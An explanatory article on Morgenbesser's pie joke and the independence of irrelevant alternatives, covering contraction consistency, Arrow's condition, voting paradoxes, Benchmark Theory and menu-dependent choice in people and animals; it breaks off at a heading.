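# Morgenbesser's pie story and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

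## The story and the rule it breaks

Morgenbesser's pie story is a short joke that philosophers and economists use to illustrate a rule of rational choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, the rule is that an option a person doesn't choose should not affect which of the other options they do choose. Someone who follows it chooses as if from a list that ranks the options from best to worst. No such list exists for someone who breaks the rule, which is why the joke appears in work on voting and in the long argument over whether a rational agent has to maximize utility.

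In the usual telling, Sidney Morgenbesser, a philosopher at Columbia University, finishes dinner and asks the waitress what there is for dessert. She says there is apple pie and blueberry pie, and he orders the apple. A moment later she comes back to say that they also have cherry, and he replies, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry pie." The apple and blueberry pies are the same as before, and he does not want the cherry.

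### Where the story comes from

Morgenbesser (1921–2004) joined Columbia's philosophy department in 1955 and later held its John Dewey chair. Yet he "rarely wrote anything" (Holt 2009, *Morgenbesserisms*), and he is famous for remarks that philosophers retell. Holt's selection of those remarks does not include the pie story.

The earliest traceable telling that names Morgenbesser dates from January 2004, about six months before his death. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, commenting on a post by Bertram (2004) on the blog Crooked Timber, copied the story from another blog and explained it as an illustration of a principle due to the economist Kenneth Arrow. The story may well be apocryphal, since Morgenbesser had by then been teaching for half a century and stories about him tend to change in the retelling. When he died that August, readers shared more of them in the comments on a second post,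 Bertram's *Sidney Morgenbesser* (2004). The philosopher Gilbert Harman complained there that the *New York Times* had reversed one famous line. Another reader had come across the best-known joke, in which Morgenbesser deflates a lecturer with the words "Yeah, yeah", with three different targets: the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, a law professor and a graduate student.

The pie example had appeared in print long before, without Morgenbesser, in a 1972 paper by the statistician Colin Blyth on paradoxes of choice among random alternatives. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, quote Blyth's case of a man who chooses apple pie over cherry every day at lunch in a cafeteria. One day blueberry is also available, and he says, "seeing that you also have B, I'll take C instead of A" (the letters are the pies' initials). He is serious. His enjoyment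 of each pie varies from day to day, and he wants the one most likely to be the most enjoyable of those on offer. That can be apple when the only alternative is cherry, but cherry when blueberry is also available. Probability theorists know the example by Blyth's name, as in the title of Vorobyev's *Blyth's paradox «of three pies»*.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit trace a companion example, in which someone's preferences among the same three pies run in a circle, through Blyth to Halmos. Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* has an even older example of a restaurant customer who changes his main course when the menu grows, though he has a reason, since he takes the longer menu as a sign of a good kitchen. Blyth may have heard a joke and added the probabilities, or someone may have removed them from his example and credited the story to Morgenbesser, but no known source settles the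 question.

Some later tellers have changed the food. In Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, a paper on decision theory, a man prefers steak to chicken, hears that there is fish, and asks for the chicken. In Szpiro's *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?*, he orders lemon tart over apple pie, then switches to the apple pie when he hears there is ice cream. Sightline, an organization in the American Northwest, kept the original pies when it retold the joke during a recount in the race for governor of Washington State. By then it had become a joke about elections. In each version, someone chooses one thing over another, learns of a third, and switches to the one he had just turned down.

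### Menus and choice functions

A *menu* is the set of options available in a given choice, and a *choice function* is a rule that says which option a person takes from each menu. The definition in Holliday and Pacuit's *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) is a little more general, because it lets the function return several options and leaves a tiebreaker to finish the job. The diner, as the man in the story may as well be called, takes exactly one pie each time. With A for apple, B for blueberry and C for cherry, his choices are:

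C({A, B}) = A

C({A, B, C}) = B

(Inside the braces C is a pie; in front of the bracket it is the choice function.)

The rule he breaks is *contraction consistency*. If a person takes an option from a large menu, the person also takes it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Economists call this Sen's property alpha, after Amartya Sen, or Chernoff's condition, after the statistician Herman Chernoff, who used it in 1954. Sen's own illustration is a sporting one: if the world champion comes from Pakistan, that player must also be the champion of Pakistan. In the notation that Holliday and Pacuit use, for any menu Y and any smaller menu Z drawn from it,

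Z ∩ C(Y) ⊆ C(Z),

which means that whatever the person chooses from Y, if it is still there in Z, belongs among the choices from Z. For the diner, Y is the menu of three pies and Z the menu of two. He takes blueberry from Y. Blueberry is still there in Z. From Z he takes apple.

No ranking without ties yields both choices if Morgenbesser always takes the highest-ranked pie available. Taking apple from {A, B} requires apple to rank above blueberry, but taking blueberry from {A, B, C} requires blueberry to rank above both apple and cherry. A utility function doesn't help, because apple's number would have to be both higher and lower than blueberry's. If ties are allowed, a diner who likes apple and blueberry equally could take either on any occasion.

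If he had instead answered "In that case, I'll have the cherry," he would not have broken the rule, and the story would have no joke. Contraction consistency applies when a menu shrinks but still contains the chosen option. Since {A, B} does not contain cherry, choosing cherry from all three does not restrict what he could have ordered earlier. The ranking cherry, apple, blueberry explains both of his choices. The rule would still require him to choose cherry if offered only apple and cherry. Staying with apple would also have satisfied the rule. When one new option joins a menu, a person who satisfies the rule either takes it or sticks with the old choice. Switching to any other option would break the rule, because the person already passed that option over on the shorter menu.

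In Gallow's version of the rule, adding an irrelevant option to the menu cannot turn an impermissible choice into a permissible one. This has the same structure as the rule for choice functions, but it concerns what a person may rationally choose rather than what the person does choose. If blueberry is the wrong choice from two pies, adding a cherry pie does not make it the right one.

The direction of the change has confused careful readers. Late on the night he posted the story, Otsuka decided that someone must have misreported it. He thought the waitress should begin with three pies and come back to say that the cherry had run out, and that Morgenbesser should then switch from apple to blueberry. He had withdrawn the correction by morning, but another reader proposed the same reversal in August. Both versions break contraction consistency, because a choice function assigns a pie to each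 menu regardless of the order in which the waitress presents the menus. In each version, the diner takes a pie from the large menu that he fails to take from the small one, and the reversal only changes that pie from blueberry to apple.

### Why the rule amounts to having a ranking

No single ranking of the pies fits the diner's choices, which is an instance of a general result. If a person chooses exactly one option from every menu drawn from a finite set, the choices satisfy contraction consistency if and only if they all follow a single strict ranking.

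Choices that follow a ranking always obey the rule. The option chosen from a large menu ranks above everything else on it, so it still ranks highest when some of the other options are removed.

To get from the rule to a ranking, we build the ranking from the person's choices. We offer the person the whole set and write the choice at the top of a list. We then remove that option, offer the rest, write the next choice underneath, and repeat until no options remain, which must happen because the set is finite. Given any menu, let x be the option on it that is highest on the list. When the person chose x for the list, they were choosing from all the options not yet listed. Those included every option on the given menu, since the others on it were listed after x. By contraction consistency, the person also chooses x from the given menu. So the person chooses the highest-ranked option from every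 menu.

The procedure puts blueberry at the top of the diner's list, because he takes blueberry from all three pies. According to that list, he should also take blueberry from {A, B}, but he took apple. A single switch like this rules out every ranking and therefore every utility function, since a strict ranking of a finite set becomes a utility function once we assign higher numbers to higher-ranked options.

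The result needs both of its provisos. Someone who takes apple over blueberry, blueberry over cherry and cherry over apple has no ranking, yet satisfies contraction consistency as long as the only menus are pairs. Adding the menu of all three creates a violation, because whichever pie this person takes from it, they reject that pie in one of the pairs. And if a person may accept several options from one menu as equally good, contraction consistency alone does not guarantee even a ranking with ties. Someone might accept both apple and blueberry when those are the only pies, but accept only apple once cherry is added. This satisfies contraction consistency, and Sen needed a further condition, property beta, to exclude it.

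### One name for several principles

Some writers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean contraction consistency, but others mean a different principle. At least four principles go by that name or are similar enough that people sometimes use it for them.

| Principle | What varies | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | The menu shrinks | The person's choice, if it is still on the menu |
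| Arrow's independence condition | How the members of a group rank other options | The group's ranking of two options that each member ranks as before |
| Luce's rule | The other options on the menu | The ratio between the probabilities of choosing two given options |
| Independence axiom for lotteries | A third lottery, mixed in the same proportion into each of two others | Which of the two a person prefers |

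Luce's rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward in 1959, applies to choices that vary from one occasion to the next, so that each option has a probability of being chosen. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, gives an example that shows how odd the rule's consequences can be. The task is to guess a person's favourite pet. The logit model, a standard statistical model that obeys Luce's rule, assigns a probability of 1/2 each to the answers "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added as a third answer, the model assigns 1/3 to each, although "feline" is only another word for a cat and no one who prefers dogs has changed their mind. A more sensible model keeps "dog" at 1/2 and gives the two words for a cat 1/4 each. This raises the ratio of "dog" to "cat" from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's rule because the rule requires the ratio to stay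 the same.

However, nobody in that population has to behave like the diner. The dog lovers answer "dog" both times, the cat lovers settle on one word or the other, and each person can be following a fixed ranking. Conversely, a diner who made a fresh random choice each time, with equal chances for every pie on the menu, would obey Luce's rule. He would still take apple from the two pies and then blueberry from the three on one evening in six.

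The shared name has caused the most confusion between contraction consistency and Arrow's condition. Holliday and Pacuit repeat the economist Kotaro Suzumura's warning about "occasional unfortunate confusions" of the two, and note a common allegation that Arrow himself mixed them up. Decision theorists also use the name for different principles. Gallow adds a footnote to distinguish his principle from a logically independent one that Podgorski calls by the same name. The pie story bears directly only on contraction consistency, because it has one chooser and two menus, whereas Arrow's condition concerns a group and, in Arrow's original framework, a fixed list of candidates.

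## Voting rules and a decision theory that make the same switch

A group of people can choose like the diner even if every one of them follows a fixed ranking. Suppose a dining club orders one pie for the whole table, and its members rank the pies like this:

| Share of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | apple | blueberry | cherry |
| 40% | blueberry | cherry | apple |
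| 35% | cherry | apple | blueberry |

If the kitchen has only apple and blueberry, the cherry lovers vote for apple, and apple wins by 60 to 40. Then the waitress finds a cherry pie. The cherry lovers vote for that instead, apple drops to 25 votes, and blueberry wins with 40. The club's choice has switched from apple to blueberry, although no member has changed their mind about any pie.

In some real elections, counting only first choices is to blame for the switch. Holliday and Pacuit discuss Florida in the 2000 US presidential election, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore with Ralph Nader also on the ballot. Most of Nader's voters probably preferred Gore to Bush, so Gore would probably have won without Nader. Ranked ballots do not always prevent the switch. Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor in 2009 by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices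 and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Bob Kiss won, although the ballots show that majorities preferred Andy Montroll to each of the other candidates, including Kiss. Montroll would have won if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run. A rule that elects whoever beats every rival head to head would have chosen Montroll with or without Wright.

Montroll would have beaten every rival head to head, but no pie in the dining club beats both of the others. Apple beats blueberry by 60 to 40, blueberry beats cherry by 65 to 35, and cherry beats apple by 75 to 25. Whichever pie the club orders, a majority prefers another, and would have got it if the third had not been available. Instant runoff eliminates apple and selects blueberry, as before. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Per hundred members, cherry gets 110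 points, blueberry 105 and apple 85, so the club orders cherry. With only blueberry and cherry on offer, it would order blueberry, so under the Borda count, adding apple makes it switch to cherry.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Holliday and Pacuit use one to prove that no voting method that follows the majority when there are two candidates can satisfy contraction consistency. Allowing ties doesn't help, because any pie that ties for first among the three loses to another pie in a two-way vote.

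### Arrow's condition

Arrow's independence condition, unlike contraction consistency, keeps the list of candidates fixed. If each voter's order of x and y is the same in two elections, the group's order of x and y must also be the same in both, even if the voters rank the other candidates differently.

The Borda count fails this test with five voters. Three rank apple first, blueberry second, and cherry third. The other two at first rank blueberry, cherry, apple, and then change to blueberry, apple, cherry.

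| The two voters' ranking | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueberry, cherry, apple | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Blueberry, apple, cherry | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Blueberry wins the first count by 7 to 6, and apple wins the second by 8 to 7. The two voters have only changed their minds about cherry. In both counts, they prefer blueberry to apple and the other three prefer apple to blueberry. Moving cherry to last place gives apple an extra point from each of the two, so apple overtakes blueberry.

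The condition is famous because it is one of the premises of Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to Holliday and Kelley's *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021), if there are at least three options, any method that always produces a complete and transitive group ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies the independence condition must be a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the group always copies one person's strict preferences.

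With a fixed list of candidates, Arrow's condition does not imply contraction consistency. A club might let its chair decide when there are three or more pies and take a majority vote when there are two. With three pies, the group's ranking is the chair's, so nobody's opinion of cherry can affect how the group ranks apple and blueberry, and Arrow's condition holds. But if the chair likes blueberry best and most members prefer apple to blueberry, the club orders blueberry when all three pies are available and apple when cherry is not.

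The implication also fails in the other direction, as the Borda count shows. Suppose cherry runs out after the five voters have handed in their original ballots. The club could keep the points it has already counted, and blueberry would still lead apple by 7 to 6. Holliday and Pacuit call this the *global* way of choosing. It always satisfies contraction consistency, because the points give the club a fixed ranking, but the points still violate Arrow's condition, as the table shows. The *local* way is to cross cherry off the ballots and count again, with 1 point for first place and 0 for second. Apple then wins by 3 to 2, so the club makes the same switch as the diner.

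A stronger version of Arrow's condition connects the two principles. It requires that if each voter ranks x and y the same way in two elections, the group must too, even if the elections have different candidates. Holliday and Pacuit prove that this version implies contraction consistency under the local way of choosing, though the converse is false. They suggest that Arrow may have had it in mind, which would explain two of his arguments that otherwise look confused. In one, a candidate dies, and Arrow insists that the result should not depend on whether the death came before or after the polling. In the other, two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With points from 4 down to 1, x wins with 10 and z comes second with 8. If we remove y and recount with points from 3 down to 1, x and z tie at 7. In both arguments, a candidate leaves the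 list while the voters' opinions stay the same, so neither supports the condition Arrow officially stated, which assumes a fixed list.

Michael Otsuka had similar trouble stating Arrow's principle in the comments on Bertram's post. At 1:22 in the morning he wrote that, by this principle, voters who would elect x over y without z would still elect x over y with z available. That is false as a claim about who wins, since z might win. Fifteen minutes later he reversed it to say that voters who would elect x with z available would still elect x without it. This is contraction consistency, and it prompted his short-lived rewriting of the joke. At 10:43 he replaced "elect" with "prefer": if a group prefers x to y when z is unavailable, it still prefers x to y when z is available. He had noticed that electing x involves more than preferring x to y, because nothing on the list may be preferred to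 the winner. His final principle follows from the stronger version of Arrow's condition. None of his three principles is the fixed-list version, because z's availability changes in all of them.

### Should a group obey either condition?

Holliday and Pacuit think voting methods should break both. They think how large a lead one candidate needs to defeat another can depend on the rest of the election, much as how tall someone must be to count as tall depends on who else we are considering. Their method, Split Cycle, discards the win with the smallest margin in each majority cycle and counts the remaining wins as defeats.

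In the dining club, apple beats blueberry by 20 points, blueberry beats cherry by 30 and cherry beats apple by 50. Split Cycle discards the smallest of these margins, which leaves blueberry as the only undefeated pie. Without cherry there is no cycle, and apple defeats blueberry. So Split Cycle makes the same switch as the diner. Adding cherry cancels apple's defeat of blueberry, but blueberry never defeats apple. Holliday and Pacuit's replacement for Arrow's condition rules out reversals of a defeat, such as the one the Borda count produced in the election with five voters.

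This is a good defence of the club, because its members' majorities form a cycle and any answer has to override one of them. It doesn't justify the result in Burlington, where electing Montroll would not have overridden any majority.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that both kinds of independence discard useful information. They separate Arrow's condition from *menu independence*, his unstated assumption that removing options from the menu never changes how the group ranks those that remain. Against Arrow's condition they use an example from Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers y, which would cure an illness that the child dies of under x. The four-to-one preference seems to favour x only if we don't know these details.

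Peitler and Schlag add four imaginary options. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. The children's preferences about these options show how little one toy matters to them compared with their lives. Arrow's condition forbids a planner choosing between x and y from using that information.

Peitler and Schlag propose two rules, each of which weakens one condition and keeps the other. Both rules scale each child's utilities from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then add them up. The first rule sets the scale using every possible option, so y scores almost 5 and x scores 4 even when they are the only options on the menu. This rule breaks Arrow's condition. The second rule sets the scale using only the options on the menu. When the menu is just x and y, each child gives 1 to the preferred option and 0 to the other, so x wins by 4 to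 1. Adding the four imaginary options makes y win with almost 5, while x and the new options get 4 each.

That planner switches from x to y because of options that nobody chooses, and the switch is an improvement. But it also shows a weakness of the menu-based rule, under which the fifth child survives only if the menu includes the other children's deaths. The rule that uses every possible option avoids this, but its results depend on which options the planner counts as possible.

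### Benchmark Theory

A single person who measures options against the rest of the menu can make the same switch. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed a decision theory that measures options this way, now known as Benchmark Theory, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013). The title refers to Gandalf's advice in *The Lord of the Rings* that all we have to decide is what to do with the time we have. Wedgwood takes this to mean that we should compare our options within each *state of nature*, a way the world might be that we can't influence, and ignore how pleasant one state is compared with another.

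For each state S, the theory takes the average value of the available acts as a benchmark, b(S). An act's score is how far it exceeds or falls short of the benchmark in each state, weighted by the probability of that state given that the person chooses the act:

score(act) = Σ P(S | act) × [value(act, S) − b(S)]

The person should choose the act with the highest score. Wedgwood's main test case comes from Andy Egan. Someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. This person would like psychopaths gone but would much rather stay alive, is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button, and would take not pressing it as proof that they aren't one. Wedgwood, like Egan, thinks pressing is irrational, although causal decision theory recommends it to anyone who is confident enough that they aren't a psychopath.

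Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (2013), adds a third act, X, which is worse than both of the others in either state:

| Act | Value if a psychopath | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 |

Without X, the benchmarks are −45 for the psychopath state and +5 for the non-psychopath state. Someone who presses is almost certainly a psychopath, so pressing scores −90 − (−45) = −45. Someone who doesn't press almost certainly isn't one, so not pressing scores 0 − 5 = −5. Not pressing scores higher, so the person should not press the button.

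With X on the menu, the benchmarks fall to −100 and 0. Pressing now scores −90 − (−100) = +10, and not pressing scores 0. X scores below zero however likely each state is. So adding X means the person should now press the button, even though nobody should perform X. The reversal happens because X lowers the benchmark by 55 in the psychopath state, which raises the score for pressing, but by only 5 in the other state.

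Wedgwood anticipated this kind of problem. A person can almost always do many dreadful things, such as giving all their money to the politician they most despise, and the mere possibility of doing them shouldn't affect which sensible option is best. He therefore leaves "insane" options out of the average. He excludes any option that the person is virtually certain never to choose, along with every *dominated* option, meaning one that some other option beats in at least one state and matches or beats in all the rest. X is dominated, so excluding it restores the original verdict.

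Schwarz replies that the first exclusion is easy to get around, since we can simply suppose that the person isn't certain of avoiding X. If people were always certain of avoiding irrational options, there would be nothing left for a decision theory to do. Excluding dominated options is harder to get around, but Schwarz thinks a theory should explain why they are bad instead of removing them beforehand. And Benchmark Theory without the exclusion sometimes favours them. In his example, a person can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that a twin in another room will make the same choice. The payoffs depend on what the twin does:

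| Own choice | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks are $40, $30 and $100. If the twin is sure to match, red scores −35, green −30 and pressing neither −40, so green comes out best. But green always pays less than the $60 guaranteed by pressing neither. If we exclude green and score the other two again, red comes out best, with −27.5 against −70 for pressing neither, although the person expects only $5 from red.

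Schwarz also reports a point from Rachael Briggs that seems to me the most damaging to the exclusion rule. If we add a state with negligible probability in which X is better than both other acts, X is no longer dominated, so it goes back into the average and pressing the button comes out best again. But a remote chance that X would turn out well seems a poor reason to press.

Wedgwood has another line of defence, which is to reject contraction consistency outright. He describes three boxes and two states, and the person's choice of box is evidence about which state is actual:

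| Box | Money in state 1 | Money in state 2 | Probability of state 2 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $900 | 90% |
| B | $2,000 | $0 | 90% |
| C | $0 | $1,800 | 10% |

When only A and B are available, the benchmarks are $1,000 and $450. A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305, and B scores −305. By the same method, B beats C with a score of −710 against −810, and C beats A with a score of 45 against −405. The boxes form a cycle, like the dining club's pies, so any choice from all three breaks contraction consistency.

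Wedgwood sees nothing wrong with this, because nobody can face two boxes and three boxes at once, and a ranking that applies only to the present menu is enough to guide the choice. *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) takes the resemblance to elections further. As Wedgwood reports the argument, each option is both a candidate and a voter, and A votes for B if B would have the higher expected utility on the assumption that the person chooses A. A version of Arrow's theorem then applies. Wedgwood answers that unanimity among such voters has no authority, because the choice should depend on how strong the case for each option is on the assumption that the person chooses it.

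Schwarz agrees with Wedgwood that a new option may sometimes change the ranking of the old ones, but objects that Benchmark Theory lets this happen in cases where the new option clearly shouldn't matter. The philosopher Robert Bassett went further in 2015 and charged that the theory requires both accepting and rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wedgwood relies on something like independence when he says that insane options should make no difference, and he rejects it when he defends the cycle of boxes. Wedgwood answers that sane options may affect the ranking and insane ones may not, which is consistent as long as there is a principled way to tell them apart.

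His own example makes that difficult. Box C never pays less than box A and pays twice as much in state 2, so A is dominated whenever C is available. But when the only alternative is B, A is a sane choice and the right one. With all three boxes available, Wedgwood's exclusion rule removes A, and B then beats C. The theory therefore selects A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, C}, as the diner does.

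## When a new option is a good reason to switch

The person choosing among Wedgwood's boxes knows what each box would pay in either state. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant knows less about his options, and he can learn something about the dishes he already knows about by hearing what else the kitchen serves.

### What a menu can tell a customer

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an example from Luce and Raiffa. A waiter offers steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter returns and says that the menu left out frog's legs and fried snails by mistake, and the customer changes his order to steak. He wants steak if the restaurant is good, but he thinks a mediocre one won't know how to cook it. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, so steak now seems a safer order, even though he wants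 neither of the new dishes.

The same reasoning works for pies. Suppose that apple is worth 6 to the diner and cherry 5, whoever bakes them. Blueberry is worth 10 if the restaurant bakes its own pies and 2 if it buys them in. He thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it bakes its own, so blueberry is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

and he orders apple. He also believes that a restaurant that bakes its own pies offers cherry with probability 0.9, and any other restaurant with probability 0.3. When the waitress mentions cherry, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

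P(bakes its own | cherry) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 2/3

Blueberry is now worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 2, or about 7.3, which is more than either apple or cherry. He therefore switches to blueberry, and the words "in that case" make sense. He would do the same at any probability above 1/2 that blueberry is worth 10, even if cherry were worth nothing to him.

This diner breaks contraction consistency even though he maximizes expected utility throughout. He switches only because he revises his belief about whether he would get a home-baked blueberry pie, and he values a home-baked one as much as before.

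If information explains the switch, it should not matter whether the diner can order the cherry. Suppose the waitress says that the restaurant normally serves cherry but has sold out. He can still choose only apple or blueberry, but he has the same evidence about the baking as he would if cherry were available. Unless selling out is a sign of bought-in pies, blueberry is still worth about 7.3, and he should still switch. If he stays with apple, the evidence about baking can't be what moved him in the original story. We could also tell him at the start who bakes the pies. He should then order blueberry if the restaurant bakes them and apple if it doesn't, whether or not cherry is available.

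A comment on the forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests a weaker rule, roughly that adding cherry should make no difference to someone who has already considered all three pies. The diner with the Bayesian calculation satisfies this rule, because he learns nothing new when cherry is offered a second time.

A new option can also reveal something bad about the option the person had chosen. In an example of Amartya Sen's, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but decides to stay at home when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this with a fixed ranking of outcomes, in which tea in a house without cocaine is best, followed by staying at home, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine. Before the second offer, accepting tea might lead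 to the best outcome, but afterwards it can only lead to one worse than staying at home. Sen calls what a person can learn this way the "epistemic value" of a menu.

Lea and Ryan ran something like the sold-out test on túngara frogs. Female frogs chose between simulated male calls: a target, a competitor, and a decoy that resembled the target but was less attractive. According to Natenzon's *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”* (2015), 37% of 118 females chose the target when they heard only the target and the competitor. When the decoy also played from the ceiling, where they couldn't reach it, 61% of 79 females chose the target.

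Natenzon thinks the frogs may be rational. Similar calls are easier to compare, so a frog might be able to tell that the target beats the decoy but not how either compares with the competitor. If all six rankings of the three calls were equally likely beforehand, the frog is left with the three that put the target above the decoy, and the target comes first in two of those. The target is then the best bet, even if the competitor is actually better.

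But an animal can also react to an unreachable option without learning anything useful from it. *C. elegans*, a roundworm, preferred one odour to another by about two to one when the third choice was a neutral solution. When a third odour replaced the solution, the preference reversed by about the same ratio, although only about 10% of the worms went to the new odour. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* attributes this to how odours interact within single sensory neurons. Such an effect could persist even if the worm couldn't reach the third odour. So the sold-out test is better at ruling out an explanation based on quality than at confirming one.

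### Animals that keep an option in reserve

Biologists have also seen honeybees, grey jays and hummingbirds violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, according to Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, *Biology Letters*, 2014) shows that an animal can do this while maximizing its rate of food gain. The model's two main premises, according to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, are that the options available now indicate which ones are likely to be available soon, and that at least one kind of food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

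The model uses each food's energy value, handling time and chances of appearing and disappearing to calculate which choices bring in the most energy per unit of time over the long run. For some values, the best choice between two foods depends on whether a third is present, even if the animal doesn't take the third. The best choices from pairs can also form a cycle, in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

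In a simplified example, a gull has two hours of daylight left and can see a crab worth 10 units of energy, which takes two hours to eat, and a fish worth 6, which takes one. Whichever it leaves will escape, so it should take the crab. If there is also a mussel that is worth 5 units, takes an hour to eat, and will still be there an hour from now, the gull should start with the fish, because the fish followed by the mussel provides 11 units. Adding the mussel switches the gull's first choice from the crab to the fish, even though the mussel is not what it eats first.

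The mussel matters because the gull will eat it later, so the gull is choosing between the crab alone and the fish followed by the mussel. The economist Herbert Gintis made a similar argument in Nature News, calling the results neither anomalous nor surprising. He argued that there are more than three options once we include their chances of appearing and disappearing. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* notes that McNamara's model produces violations of independence only when options may be unavailable later. The model could explain the diner's switch if he were planning a second dessert, but not if he eats only one slice.

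The gull should also fail the sold-out test. If another bird has just eaten the mussel, the gull will have nothing to eat after the fish and should go back to the crab. The restaurant case is different because a cherry pie that has sold out is still evidence that the restaurant bakes well.

An animal may benefit from an extra option even if it never uses it. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a dangerous feeding option with a high yield. A well-fed animal should avoid this option, but having it available for emergencies lets the animal feed somewhere safer and less productive now. Without it, the animal might have to take more risks straight away. Fawcett and colleagues stress that the usual axioms apply to one-off choices, whereas animals face long sequences of choices. They also suggest that a rule that works in the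 wild may work badly in a laboratory, where the options in one trial may not predict those in the next.

### The last apple

A switch can be reasonable even when the person learns nothing about the options. In another of Sen's examples, a guest at dinner can take the last apple from the basket or have nothing. She politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. With x for nothing, y for the first apple and z for the second, her choices are

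C({x, y}) = x

C({x, y, z}) = y

which is exactly the diner's pattern. She already knew what the apple was like, but the second apple means that she can take the first without being greedy. If someone eats the second apple before the basket reaches her, she should go back to taking nothing, however many apples she knows there used to be. She fails the sold-out test too, and again for a good reason.

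Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore distinguish menu-dependent information from menu-dependent criteria. The restaurant customer cares about the quality of his steak, which we can describe without mentioning the rest of the menu, whereas the guest cares about not taking the last apple, which depends on what else is in the basket. Luce and Raiffa give another example of a menu-dependent criterion, in which an arbitrator compares what each party gets with the most that party could have got. If some settlements become unavailable and the original choice now gives one side the most it could get, the arbitrator switches to a settlement that leaves both sides a little disappointed.

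Bossert and Suzumura model a norm as a list of the options it forbids on each menu. The guest's norm forbids y on the menu {x, y} but forbids no option on the menu {x, y, z}. A person must choose the best permitted option, so the guest can follow one fixed ranking that puts taking an apple above taking nothing.

A norm could explain the pies in the same way. Suppose the diner likes blueberry best, someone else is paying, and he thinks it rude to order the most expensive dessert. If the only options are apple and blueberry, and blueberry costs more, he orders apple. If the restaurant also has cherry, which costs more still, he can order blueberry. But Bossert and Suzumura's method allows any list of forbidden choices, including one that arbitrarily forbids blueberry whenever there is no cherry, so it can represent a norm without showing that anyone has a reason to follow it.

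Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes from such cases that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

### More than one ranking

Another approach gives the person several rankings and lets the menu determine which one applies. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler 2002) explains a choice function by a set of rankings, where the option chosen from each menu is the highest-ranked one available in at least one ranking. Luce and Raiffa's customer needs two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner also needs two, and can rank apple first when cherry is unavailable and blueberry first when it is available.

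Every choice function has an explanation of this kind, since we could give each menu its own ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore count the smallest number of rankings needed, and treat an explanation as less meaningful when it needs more of them. They prove that N options never require more than N − 1 rankings. To see why, suppose the person doesn't choose option b from the full menu. For every other option, write a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses an option other than b from some menu, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the person chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option at the top places b above everything on the menu.

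With three pies, two rankings can explain any pattern of choices. There are 24 possible choice functions, because each of the three pairs allows two choices and the full menu allows three. Six of them follow a single ranking, and the other 18 need exactly two. Saying that the diner has two rankings therefore adds nothing to saying that his choices don't follow a single ranking.

Two rankings would be more informative on a long menu, because the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero as N grows. But needing only a few rankings doesn't make a switch reasonable. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who acts as morally as possible unless that would require too great a sacrifice, and then does whatever is best for himself. A diner could treat health and taste the same way. He orders apple pie because it is healthier than blueberry and tastes fine. Then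 he hears about a cherry pie that is healthier still but tastes terrible, so he gives up on health and orders the tastiest pie, blueberry. He has two clear rankings and a rule for switching between them, but no good reason to give up the apple pie, which is as healthy and pleasant as before.

A pattern of choices that takes many rankings to explain can still be reasonable. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine because they suspect the cheapest is undrinkable. Explaining that habit for 16 wines takes four rankings, even though the habit is easy to state and perhaps sensible.

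### Picking

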